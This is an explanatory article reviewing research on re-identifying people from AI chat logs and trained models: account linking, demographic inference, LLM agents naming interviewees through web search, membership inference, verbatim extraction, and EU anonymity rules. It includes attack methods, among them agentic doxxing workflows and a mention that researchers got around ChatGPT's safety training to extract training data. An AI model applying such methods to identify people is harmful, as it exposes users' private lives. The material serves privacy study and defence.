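Some companies sell anonymous access to AI assistants by relaying their customers' prompts to a provider such as OpenAI without an IP address or account name. The provider still sees the text, and it may have older chats from the same person's own account. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could link the anonymous prompts to those older chats, using their cleaned versions of WildChat and the SWE-Chat coding conversations.

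The researchers sorted each dataset by date and treated the latest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the earlier ones as belonging to known accounts. An embedding model from Google turned the user's side of each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. In the simplest attack, called nearest-neighbour matching, a program finds the known conversation most similar to an anonymous one and guesses that both have the same author.

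Some people in the latest quarter had no earlier conversations, so any guess about them would be wrong. The program therefore accepts a match only if its confidence is above a threshold. Pham and colleagues measured two rates:

- **Detection and identification rate:** the share of known users with at least one anonymous conversation correctly linked to their account.
- **False acceptance rate:** the share of unknown users with at least one conversation wrongly linked to somebody's account.

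With the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 10%, the attacks identified 50–75% of the known coding users and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing identified at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the WildChat users. The coding test had only about 30 known users, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points. The WildChat tests had between 500 and 1,500 known users.

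### One correct link is enough

People with many conversations are easier to identify because a single correct link counts as success. If a program has a 5% chance of linking each conversation correctly, independently of the others, it identifies someone with seven conversations 30% of the time and someone with 27 conversations 75% of the time. Users averaged seven conversations in the WildChat data and 27 in the SWE-Chat data, though only some of these fell in the anonymous quarter. This difference in conversations per user probably explains part of the gap between the two results.

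The measure also ignores some wrong links. Suppose a known user has 20 anonymous chats, and the program links one to her account and four to strangers' accounts. She counts as identified, and the four wrong links do not affect the false acceptance rate, which covers only unknown users. The provider could not tell which of the five links was right, but the one correct link may still be serious for the user if that chat was about an illness.

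Most chats contain little text for an attacker to analyse. The median WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user, compared with 335 for the blog posts in an earlier study of authorship. Longer conversations were easier to link when the program used embeddings.

Re-identification succeeded less often when the known conversations were older, although the success rate stayed well above chance. Part of the decline may come from changes in what people asked and how they wrote. The mix of known and unknown users also changed between the tests, so the effect of time alone is uncertain. Adding more old conversations did not necessarily help, because it also added candidates.

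The coding result may depend more on recognising projects than on recognising people. Even without project names and file paths, two conversations about the same unusual software will resemble each other. When a conversation had no username, Pham and colleagues used the project as the author's identity, unless it was linked to several people. People working on the same company's software would be harder to tell apart.

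On WildChat, a method that counted four-character sequences did about as well as the embeddings at low false acceptance rates. These sequences reflect a user's spelling and punctuation, but also which language they write in. WildChat is multilingual, so some of its users may have been easy to link simply because they wrote in a rare language, as the violin teacher does.

### Rebuilding a trace from loose chats

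An attacker with no known accounts can still try to group anonymous chats by author. This would partly restore the persistent user ID that a data holder had removed. Pham and colleagues scored the groups on precision, the share of a chat's group written by the same author, and recall, the share of that author's chats that are in the group. If a group of eight chats contains four of the ten that one person wrote, precision for those four is 50% and recall is 40%.

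The combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.45–0.6 for the coding chats and 0.4–0.5 for WildChat. Simple baselines, such as putting every chat in its own group, scored 0.1–0.3. A user's trace can therefore be partly rebuilt from the text after the user ID is removed, but the rebuilt groups contain many errors.

A log that keeps the user ID gives an attacker much more text to compare. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports an experiment that split each Reddit user's comment history into two accounts, leaving out a year of comments in between. Each half often contained hundreds of comments. Language models summarised the halves, searched for similar summaries among 10,000 candidates and compared the best matches. They identified about a third of 5,000 users, and 99% of their guesses were correct.

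A second experiment measured more directly how the amount of text affects re-identification. The researchers matched people's comments in a large Reddit film community to their comments in smaller ones, using only the films they discussed. With 90% of its guesses correct, the method identified 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Reddit users write for an audience, so these percentages may not apply to assistant chats, but more shared detail should help an attacker in either setting.

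### Why most matches can be wrong

The effect of a 10% false acceptance rate depends on how many unknown users there are. Suppose a relay service has 11,000 customers, of whom 1,000 also have an account with the provider (known users) and 10,000 do not (unknown users). At the WildChat rates, the provider would correctly link at least one chat for about 100 of the known users and wrongly link at least one chat for about 1,000 of the unknown users. Only about 9% of these 1,100 people would have a correct link, and the share would be lower still if it included known users whose chats the provider linked to the wrong accounts.

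At the rates for coding users, the program would link 500–750 people correctly and still link 1,000 falsely. If the numbers of known and unknown users were reversed, the WildChat rates would give 1,000 correct and 100 false matches, so about 91% of the same program's matches would be correct.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives a general formula. Let π be the share of targets who have a match among the candidates. Of those targets, the method identifies a share *T* correctly and links a share *M* to the wrong person. It also names somebody for a share *F* of the targets who have no match. The proportion of its answers that are correct, called precision, is

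πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

In the example, π is 1/11, *T* and *F* are both 10%, and leaving out *M* gives 9%.

The researchers used this formula to estimate how their Reddit method would perform if matches were rare. They report that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the method would still identify at least 9% of the people with one, at 90% precision. This would require *F* to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to support the claim. Even if the method named nobody for any of them, the true value of *F* could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and precision would then be about 1.5%.

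A list of matches can still be useful to an attacker when most of them are wrong. A journalist or investigator might check 1,100 leads to find 100 people. An employer who punished everyone on the list would mostly punish people for chats they did not write.

### How much people reveal in chats

Removing names and addresses from chat logs would still leave a lot of personal detail. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* examined 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. About a quarter of these concerned work or education, and many others habits or mood. Only 2% of them, or about 0.7% of all messages, fell into the category of personal identifiers.

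The share is much lower in a study of chats that people had made public through links. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 such conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and found private information in 8.1%, most often locations and personal details such as names and jobs.

The first percentage is a share of messages and includes ordinary remarks about daily life, while the second is a share of conversations and uses a narrower definition. People had chosen to share the conversations in the second study, so they may have left out the most private ones.

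The 8.1% is probably too low even for shared chats. Mollaeefar and colleagues had three privacy experts check 200 conversations, deliberately chosen to include chats with and without disclosures. The experts agreed with 83% of the detector's reports of private information, but the detector found only 69% of the conversations that contained any. The experts found private information in 31 of the 117 conversations that the detector had cleared. If those 117 were typical of all the chats it cleared, the true share would be about 31%. They may not have been typical, so this is only a rough estimate.

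Long conversations were riskier. Private information appeared in 20% of those in which the user wrote more than about 15,000 characters, and 60% of these disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. People may become less careful as they go on, or they may need to give more details to solve a complicated problem.

### Inferring country, gender and age

The study of donated histories also tested what a model could infer about users without their explicit statements about themselves. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, to remove messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to predict the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They checked the predictions against the users' survey answers and the gender recorded by the recruitment platform.

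The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the accuracy of the model's answers with the share of each group that it found. They were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The results for individual groups imply these approximate shares of users:

| Trait | Model was right | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

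The country result is less surprising than it looks because many of the Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese, and the filter's categories did not include places. The paper describes a separate step that detected names, including place names, but is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them before the test. The messages given to the model may therefore have included the names of some users' own cities.

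When the model's final answer was right, the first 5% of a person's history was usually enough to infer country and gender, while age typically took about 70%. A short extract from a long history can therefore reveal some traits almost as well as the whole history.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as evidence that the user was male and often treated fluent English as evidence that the user was American. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and correctly identified only about half of the Pakistani users. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

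These errors limit how useful the traits are for finding a person. If mistakes about the three traits are independent, the model gets all three right for only about 32% of users, so an attacker who kept only the candidates matching all three guesses would usually discard the right person. Even correct guesses would leave many candidates. If 2% of an assistant's 100 million users are Nigerian, 40% of those are women and 35% of the women are aged 25 to 34, then 280,000 people share the three traits.

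If a company uses inferred traits to choose advertisements, a person whose traits the model got wrong may receive offers meant for somebody else. For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could also infer traits from Google and YouTube histories. The chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

### Naming people with web search

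A language model with web search can try to name an author without a list of known accounts. It collects clues from the text, searches for people or publications that fit them, and rejects candidates who conflict with other details. Li tried this on Anthropic's interviews with scientists. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Others soon repeated the experiment, and *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended it to all 1,250 interviews.

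The table also includes an experiment that matched LinkedIn profiles to a fixed set of Hacker News accounts. In all the other experiments, the models searched the open web.

| Study | Starting material | Candidate pool | Result | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 of 125 scientist interviews, all mentioning published work | Publications on the web | 6 linked to published works | Li compared the interviews with the publications |
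| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 of the same 125 interviews | Anyone on the web | 9 judged correct, 2 wrong | The researchers compared the interviews with academic profiles |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | Summaries of 338 Hacker News users' activity | Anyone on the web | 226 correct, 25 wrong | Users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 987 LinkedIn profiles | 1,000 Hacker News accounts | 68% found at 90% precision | Same kind of link |
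| Ko and colleagues | Scientist interviews from the same 125 | Anyone on the web | 6 supported by public evidence | The researchers compared clues with public records |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 people | Anyone on the web | 1 person named | The users belonged to the researchers' own group |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | Anyone on the web | 43 consistent matches | Repeated searches gave the same name |
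| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | Anyone on the web | 47–48% correct for the best models | They knew whom each interview was based on |

Only one of these experiments used ordinary chats with an assistant. Ko and colleagues chose 30 conversations with privacy-relevant content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, leaving out those mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave all 30 conversations to a model at once. The model used the location, employer and research topic to narrow the candidates to a small group. Publications reduced that group to a few people, and the dates of events in the chats fitted only one person's career.

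The model succeeded on one of the 30 conversations, or about 3%. Because the conversations came from at most 12 people, it named at least one in 12 of them. But a sample of a dozen members of a research group is not enough to show how often the method would work on ordinary users. Ko and colleagues say that their cases show that such identification happens, not how common it is.

The scientist interviews overlap, so their results do not add up to 21 different people. Ko and colleagues could not tell whether their six were the same as Li's. The percentages depend on which interviews the researchers left out. Li's six are 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, but 5% of all 125. Some interviews were linked to a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author, but a paper with several authors may leave doubt about which of them gave the interview.

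### Checking a name without an answer key

The interviews have no public list of participants, so Li had to judge each match by reading the interview alongside the publication and comparing methods, results, dates and the make-up of the team. In a seventh case, the model's confidence was very high, but the project was probably still under review, and the model had found earlier papers by largely the same group of authors. Li did not count this as a success, but the interviewee could become identifiable if the new paper is published.

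Wen and Li looked for consistency instead. Their first search of the 1,250 interviews produced 124 high-confidence candidates, but 60 of these were the interview dataset itself rather than a person. They repeated the searches for the interviews that led to individuals and generally accepted a match only if the same name appeared in at least three of four runs. They accepted 43 matches, 3.4% of the interviews, and almost all of them passed this test. The test removes random errors, but not cases where the model finds the same plausible but wrong person every time.

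To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li created simulated interviews with people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. A language model used those pages to write an interview with each person about AI at work, leaving out direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li also kept results from the original Reddit forum out of the searches.

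The best models named 47–48% of the people in the synthetic test, about 14 times the share of matches in the real interviews. The two figures measure different things, and the synthetic test was also much easier, because everyone in it had a public web page and the details in the synthetic interviews came from pages that the models could find. Real interviewees may have no such page, or may describe work that never appears online.

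When attempts in the experiment failed, it was usually because the search never found the person. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models gave the correct answer 91% of the time. Three models that anyone can download named 15–28% of the people from memory alone.

The models' confidence ratings also helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For the six best-calibrated models with web search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, depending on the model, compared with 89–97% of the names rated high or very high confidence. Such ratings would help an attacker who has no other way to confirm a match, at least when the targets are as easy to find as the people in this test.

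### Whether scientists and developers are unusually easy to find

Scientists leave detailed public records of their work, and few people describe their jobs in terms that match a searchable publication as closely as Anthropic's interviewees did. Developers on public coding projects also leave many public traces. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* acknowledges that the Hacker News users it studied were probably much easier to identify than most people with pseudonymous accounts.

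In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, models named an average of 51% of professors but 6% of actors, counting only high-confidence answers. A university, a research area and a list of publications often point to one person, while a film has a large cast, so professors can be easier to identify even if actors are more famous.

The Hacker News researchers argue that their method should guess wrongly no more often for an average person than for the people in their test. The occupational results are consistent with this. High-confidence names were correct 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors, but both groups had about six wrong names per 100 interviews. There were so few correct names for actors that the wrong ones made up about half the total. An attacker who relied on the accuracy measured for professors would therefore accuse many innocent people.

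People outside research can be identified too. Wen and Li also found consistent matches in the interviews with the general workforce, using professional and business websites. In the AOL searches, Ko and colleagues identified some people through business registrations, licences and competitions. The violin teacher could be easy to find if her new studio has a website in Icelandic. A nurse who writes about night shifts at a large hospital may have nothing online that matches her chats, even if they are just as personal.

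The nurse's colleagues could still recognise her from a story about one of those shifts. Readers who already know the author need neither a public record nor a search engine, but none of these experiments tested such readers. The web search results are therefore weak evidence about the risk from partners, friends and colleagues.

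## What training does to a user's traces

A company that trains a model on its users' chats has both a training set and a trained model, and the two carry different risks. The training set is a collection of texts, so anyone who obtains it can search it, group the texts by author and compare them with outside sources, as with any other log. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is. It contains no table of users or list of chats.

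An attacker who has only the model can't look up the violin teacher's trace. But the model may still reproduce part of one of her chats, or give her texts slightly higher probabilities than if it hadn't been trained on them.

### From a chat to a change in the weights

Suppose the violin teacher has had 300 chats and allows the company to train on them. The large assistant providers do not publish their full procedures, but the usual steps would affect her trace roughly like this:

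| Step | What happens | What still joins her chats |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks some chats, such as those she rated | Her user ID |
| Removal of IDs | It deletes the link to her account | A persistent code if one remains, otherwise only the text |
| Filtering | Software masks names and drops unsuitable chats | Her language, topics and style |
| Deduplication | Software drops near-identical texts | The same, with fewer repeats |
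| Splitting | Each chat becomes one or more training examples | Messages within a chat often stay together, separate chats do not |
| Mixing | A program shuffles her examples among millions of others | Only the text |
| Weight updates | Each batch of examples slightly changes the weights | Nothing, because the model holds no records |

A company may keep the persistent code in its training set, for instance to limit how many texts each person contributes. The stored set is then still a pseudonymised log, even though the model is never trained on the code.

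Mixing the training data thoroughly separates one person's chats. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and methods. The stage used 12.2 million chunks of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's weights were updated after every 512 chunks. If the teacher's 300 chats filled one chunk each and the chunks were in random order, on average fewer than two pairs of those chats would fall in the same update.

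How a company turns chats into training examples also matters. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a smaller set of examples, typically by making the assistant's reply more probable given the messages before it. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) points out that personal details in a reply therefore affect training directly, while details that only the user typed affect it indirectly. If the teacher gives her address and the assistant copies it into a letter, fine-tuning on that chat trains the model to produce the address.

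Fine-tuning normally ignores who wrote each text, as Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) note in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. One person's texts can still affect the model jointly. If the teacher's chats are all in Icelandic and many are about string lessons, they push the weights in similar directions, and the model may get better at predicting what she writes next.

### Why a model has no unicity

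Measuring unicity means counting the traces that match a few known details, but a model has no traces to count. It assigns some probability to any text, including text nobody has written. If the company trained the model only on the conversations, without their timestamps, knowing two times, to the minute, when someone used the assistant doesn't help an attacker identify that person from the model.

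The unicity of the training set is a poor guide to what the model will leak. If 500 employees of one company paste the same confidential notice into their chats, the notice singles out none of them, but a model could easily memorise it because it is repeated. A chat that is unique in the log, however, may hardly affect the weights.

Researchers test for three kinds of leak. In verbatim extraction, they try to make a model reproduce its training text. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a developer trained the model on a particular text, and in user-level inference, whether the developer trained it on a particular person's texts.

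### Reproducing text word for word

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard extraction test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text. Extraction succeeds if the model produces the other 50 exactly. This requires near certainty at every step. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the probability of producing all 50 is 0.99^50, or 61%. At 90% per token, it is 0.5%.

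In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used membership inference to pick out likely copies of training data. Early attacks of this kind recovered hundreds of sequences, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from several models. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts that they also got around ChatGPT's safety training, which made it reproduce more of its training data. This showed that a production chatbot could leak training text, but not that the text included users' chats.

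An output that looks private may also be invented, so *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts only values that occur in the training data. Its researchers gave the open model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of one company's messages in the training data.

Even an exact match may be a coincidence if the text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with similar passages that it had not. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it reproduced the text for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. With optimised prompts, the researchers also made Llama 2 13B produce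 a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

A comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorisation that no attacker could exploit. The lowest probability at which Llama 3.1 70B could be said to have memorised a 50-token passage from a book was 10^−27. That is an average of about 29% per token, well above chance, but nobody could generate enough outputs to see the passage appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorised it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

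### Whether a developer used a particular text

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tests whether a model trained on it. The simplest test checks how probable the text is under the model, but ordinary phrases are probable under any model. Better tests compare that probability with the text's probability under a reference model that did not train on it. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

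Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well a very well-equipped attacker could do against models of up to a billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, with each text used once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so an attacker could still detect that a model was trained on a chat even if the model never reproduces it.

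Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into OLMo's training data. They had an even better reference model, the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents. In the main test, which covered 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single insertion raised the average probability of each token by about 2%. The AUC was 0.767 with the reference model and at most 0.566 without one.

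An AUC of 0.767 sounds useful, but a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the used ones. As with linking anonymous chats to accounts, most flags are wrong when true cases are rare. For 100,000 documents, the results would be:

| Share that the developer used | Used documents flagged | Unused documents flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
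| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

The detection rate varied widely between kinds of text. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind, still allowing 1% false alarms, they detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The study did not test chats, but many of them are also short, so the overall average may understate their risk.

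### Whether it used a particular person's texts

Kandpal and colleagues examined an attacker who has some of a person's writing but not necessarily the texts used for training. For *m* texts, the attacker calculates

(1/m) × Σ log(probability under the fine-tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model).

A text that is twice as probable under the fine-tuned model adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum, and one that is half as probable subtracts the same amount. If the average exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the developer trained on that person's texts.

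The test worked best on the Enron emails, with an AUC of 0.88 for a small model from the GPT-Neo family. It reached 0.66 for news articles, where each website counted as a user, and 0.56 for Reddit comments. Emails often contain names and signatures, and the Enron data had only 136 senders, so each contributed a noticeable share. At a 5% false alarm rate, the attack detected 27.9% of the Enron senders in the training data (19 of 68), and at 1% it detected 4.4% (3 of 68). With so few people, these percentages are rough estimates.

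The Enron result probably exaggerates the risk for a user of a large assistant. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, the signal from one person is at most their share of the data multiplied by a measure of how unusual their writing is. The average Enron sender contributed 1/136 of the data, while the average user among 100 million contributes 1/100,000,000.

However, the mathematical model assumes that the trained model captures the overall pattern of the data perfectly and memorises nothing else. In the OLMo experiment, each document was a tiny part of the data but still had a measurable effect. These effects add up across documents. When Banaei and colleagues pooled ten documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.949. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the documents had been in the training data. A user's dozen chats are in some ways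 like a small collection of documents, so an attacker may be able to detect them as a group even when no single chat can be detected alone.

That attacker would need the exact chats, comparable texts that the company did not train on, and a very similar reference model. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was a publicly available earlier version of OLMo. Outsiders cannot train a near-copy of ChatGPT, so for now this kind of test is much more practical for the company, or for someone studying an open model.

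The choice of comparison texts is just as important. After training, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. When the researchers compared 13 such papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the papers had been in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on other Icelandic music teachers' chats might predict the violin teacher's letters unusually well even if the company had never used hers.

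### Recovering details about a named person

Furukawa and Oprea tested whether someone who knows a person's name could recover other details about that person from a fine-tuned model. They assigned medical and legal questions from Reddit to invented people and extended the questions into conversations in which an assistant handled personal details. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on the conversations.

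The attack prompts the model to complete a sentence about the person and ranks the possible answers by probability. For cities and birth dates, it subtracts the score that the same answer gets without the person's name, so that common answers do not always win. These are the shares of medical cases in which the right answer was among the top 50:

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
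|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

The model could often guess an email address before fine-tuning because addresses tend to contain the person's name, so only the increase after fine-tuning indicates a leak. For birth dates, even the rate after fine-tuning was close to chance, since 50 random guesses spread over 60 years would also include the right date about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who had the person's whole record with the personal details removed did better, finding the city in 22.6% of cases and the birth date in 2.6%.

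The researchers repeated the name-only attack on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model they had fine-tuned through Google's interface. Success within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities. The attacker would still have to work out which of the 50 answers was right. The researchers trained the model on the conversations five times, so a company that trains on each chat once would probably leak less.

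No published study appears to have recovered a real assistant user's chats from a production model. This is only weak reassurance, because an outsider who got a model to produce a convincing chat usually could not check whether it came from the company's private training set.

Researchers can check what an open model has memorised by comparing its outputs with its training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the special markers that open a user's turn and let it write the rest. They compared a million outputs with the 939,000 examples used to fine-tune the model. They found hardly any memorisation when they compared spelling, but at least ten times as much when they compared meaning. Users of closed assistants normally cannot control the markers, so the attack doesn't directly apply to those assistants.

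Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure of a privacy leak. In one example, the model reproduced a maths question but changed several of the wrong options. The copy would be just as useful for training another model. But if the model reproduced the violin teacher's letter with a different name, town and instrument, it would reveal very little about her.

### Repetition, model size and rare strings

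Repetition has the clearest effect. For scientific papers in the OLMo experiment, these were the shares caught with 1% false alarms:

| Times the paper appeared | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The results for repeated papers are approximate because each level had only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues found the same tendency when they used half as much data but went through it twice, which raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

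Most people don't have the same chat eight times, but they may paste the same signature or description of themselves into many chats. Removing duplicate chats would leave those passages in place. Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of repeated passages by adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a simulated Reddit user's comments, which raised the attack's AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Removing exact duplicates from the news articles lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59, so repetition explained only part of the attack's success.

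The amount a person contributes also matters. For simulated news sites that shared a ten-token phrase, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles per site to almost 0.5 with five.

Larger models generally memorise more text that an attacker can extract. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, where the attacker also knew a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found within five guesses by 13.8 percentage points for a model with 14 billion parameters and 4.8 points for one with 7 billion, but did not raise it for one with 3 billion. Size had no consistent effect on the other attacks. User-level inference worked equally well on GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the AUC for membership inference was higher for a model with 85 million parameters (0.70) than for one with a billion (0.55).

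A model is unlikely to produce a rare string by chance, so a rare string in its output is stronger evidence of memorisation than a common one. Rare strings can still be hard to extract, as the results for birth dates show. The greatest risk comes from strings that are rare in the data as a whole but appear repeatedly in one person's chats, such as an unusual email signature.

Later training does not reliably erase the evidence. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. But their peak was much higher than that of late documents, because each early update changed the weights more, so they ended up about as detectable as late ones. After the training that turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

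### Memorised chats and general knowledge

Suppose someone gives a model the violin teacher's letter without her signature, and it correctly names her as the author. It may have memorised a chat in which she signed the letter. Or it may have learned from her studio's website that an Icelandic violinist teaches in Uruguay, and inferred that she wrote the letter. The model has leaked information from her chats only if it memorised the signed letter.

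To tell whether the answer comes from the chats, a researcher needs a similar model that was not trained on them. If that model also outputs the teacher's name, the answer probably comes from general knowledge. Furukawa and Oprea made this comparison by testing each model before and after fine-tuning. They also left out people assigned to New York or Los Angeles, because the original model predicted those cities for almost everyone.

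A model can name people from general knowledge alone. Wen and Li's simulated interviews were new, so the open models that named people in them from memory must have relied on what they had learned from other sources. Removing the violin teacher's chats from the training set would not prevent this kind of identification.

### When chats become labels

A company can also use chats to teach a model which answers people prefer. If the violin teacher clicks thumbs up, her chat can become an example of a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company trains a reward model on such ratings, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant learns from the scores and doesn't have to copy the rated answers. Direct preference learning skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the preferred and rejected answers.

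In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured how much text a model memorises by each route. They counted a piece of code as memorised if the trained model reproduced it almost exactly and a control model did not.

| Use of the examples | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training a reward model | 0.9% |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2–19.5% |
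| Prompts in reinforcement learning | Less than 0.5% |

The figures for direct preference learning come from different models, and the test for prompts used different lengths of text, so small differences between the rows mean little. The gap between reward models and direct fine-tuning is large enough to matter, and it also appeared with invented file paths that contained people's names. A directly fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in 50% of cases, while a model trained with a reward model never did.

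Pappu and colleagues conclude that direct preference learning is riskier than using a reward model. Their results clearly support this for ordinary code, but the evidence that direct preference learning exposes more personal details is weak, because it reproduced the personal file paths in only 0.6% of cases.

Training with a reward model does not remove much of what the assistant has already memorised. According to the paper's abstract, most examples memorised during fine-tuning remain memorised afterwards, but in its main test on code the share was slightly less than half, at 43–47%.

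The reward model may also reveal which examples it was trained on. A reward model gave good and bad examples clearly different scores if it had been trained on them and similar scores if it had not. An attacker would need access to the reward model to exploit this. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that attackers can use membership inference on the assistant itself to detect preference data.

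### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) stated that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even if it contains no readable records, and that national authorities should assess each claim of anonymity individually. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions, judged by the same "reasonably likely" standard as a dataset. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

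The company has to demonstrate this with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. A failed extraction attempt is useful evidence but not proof, because Cooper and colleagues show that a model can memorise text that a particular attack fails to produce. Conversely, if the people in Furukawa and Oprea's data had been real, it would be hard to call the increase in recovered email addresses insignificant.

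An attacker can also learn sensitive information without extracting any text, by showing that a model was trained on a particular person's texts. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, if a company fine-tunes a model only on texts from people with a rare disease, anyone who can show that it used a person's texts learns that the person has the disease.

Later developments could affect how authorities apply the opinion. The opinion draws on the regulators' 2014 guidance on anonymisation, which the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 are due to replace. *EDPS v SRB* made the status of pseudonymised data depend on who holds them. The case did not concern AI models, but similar reasoning might distinguish a customer who can only chat with a model from a developer who can inspect its weights and compare its outputs with the training set.

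Even if a model is anonymous, the stored training set may still be personal data.

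## Protections and their measured effect

Most protections for chat logs stop one kind of attack and do little against others. Deleting a violin teacher's user ID makes it hard to link the times she used the assistant, but a letter she signed in a chat still contains her name. Masking her name doesn't stop an employer who knows when she was online from identifying her logs by their timestamps.

### User IDs and times

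Without a user ID, an attacker cannot combine several known times, because nothing shows which conversations came from the same person. A provider can also rotate the ID, for instance by changing it every month. Two random times in a year then fall under the same ID only about 8% of the time, and with three known times, the chance that at least two share an ID is 24%. This protects well against a colleague who remembers a few occasions. However, an employer with network records may know several times in every month, and could identify each month's fragment separately and then join them.

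Recording less precise times makes users harder to identify, but an attacker can make up for the lost precision with a few more observations, much as with phone locations. In the earlier example of a million users with seven conversations each, if the log gives only dates, an attacker who knows four days on which the target used the assistant can still single them out roughly 95% of the time. If the log gives only weeks, an attacker who knows four of the target's weeks is left with about 100 other users who also match.

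The two measures work better together. If each code lasts four weeks and the log gives only the week of each conversation, there are 15 possible patterns of active weeks. Those patterns would not single out anyone in a large log, although the number of conversations per week might still expose the heaviest users.

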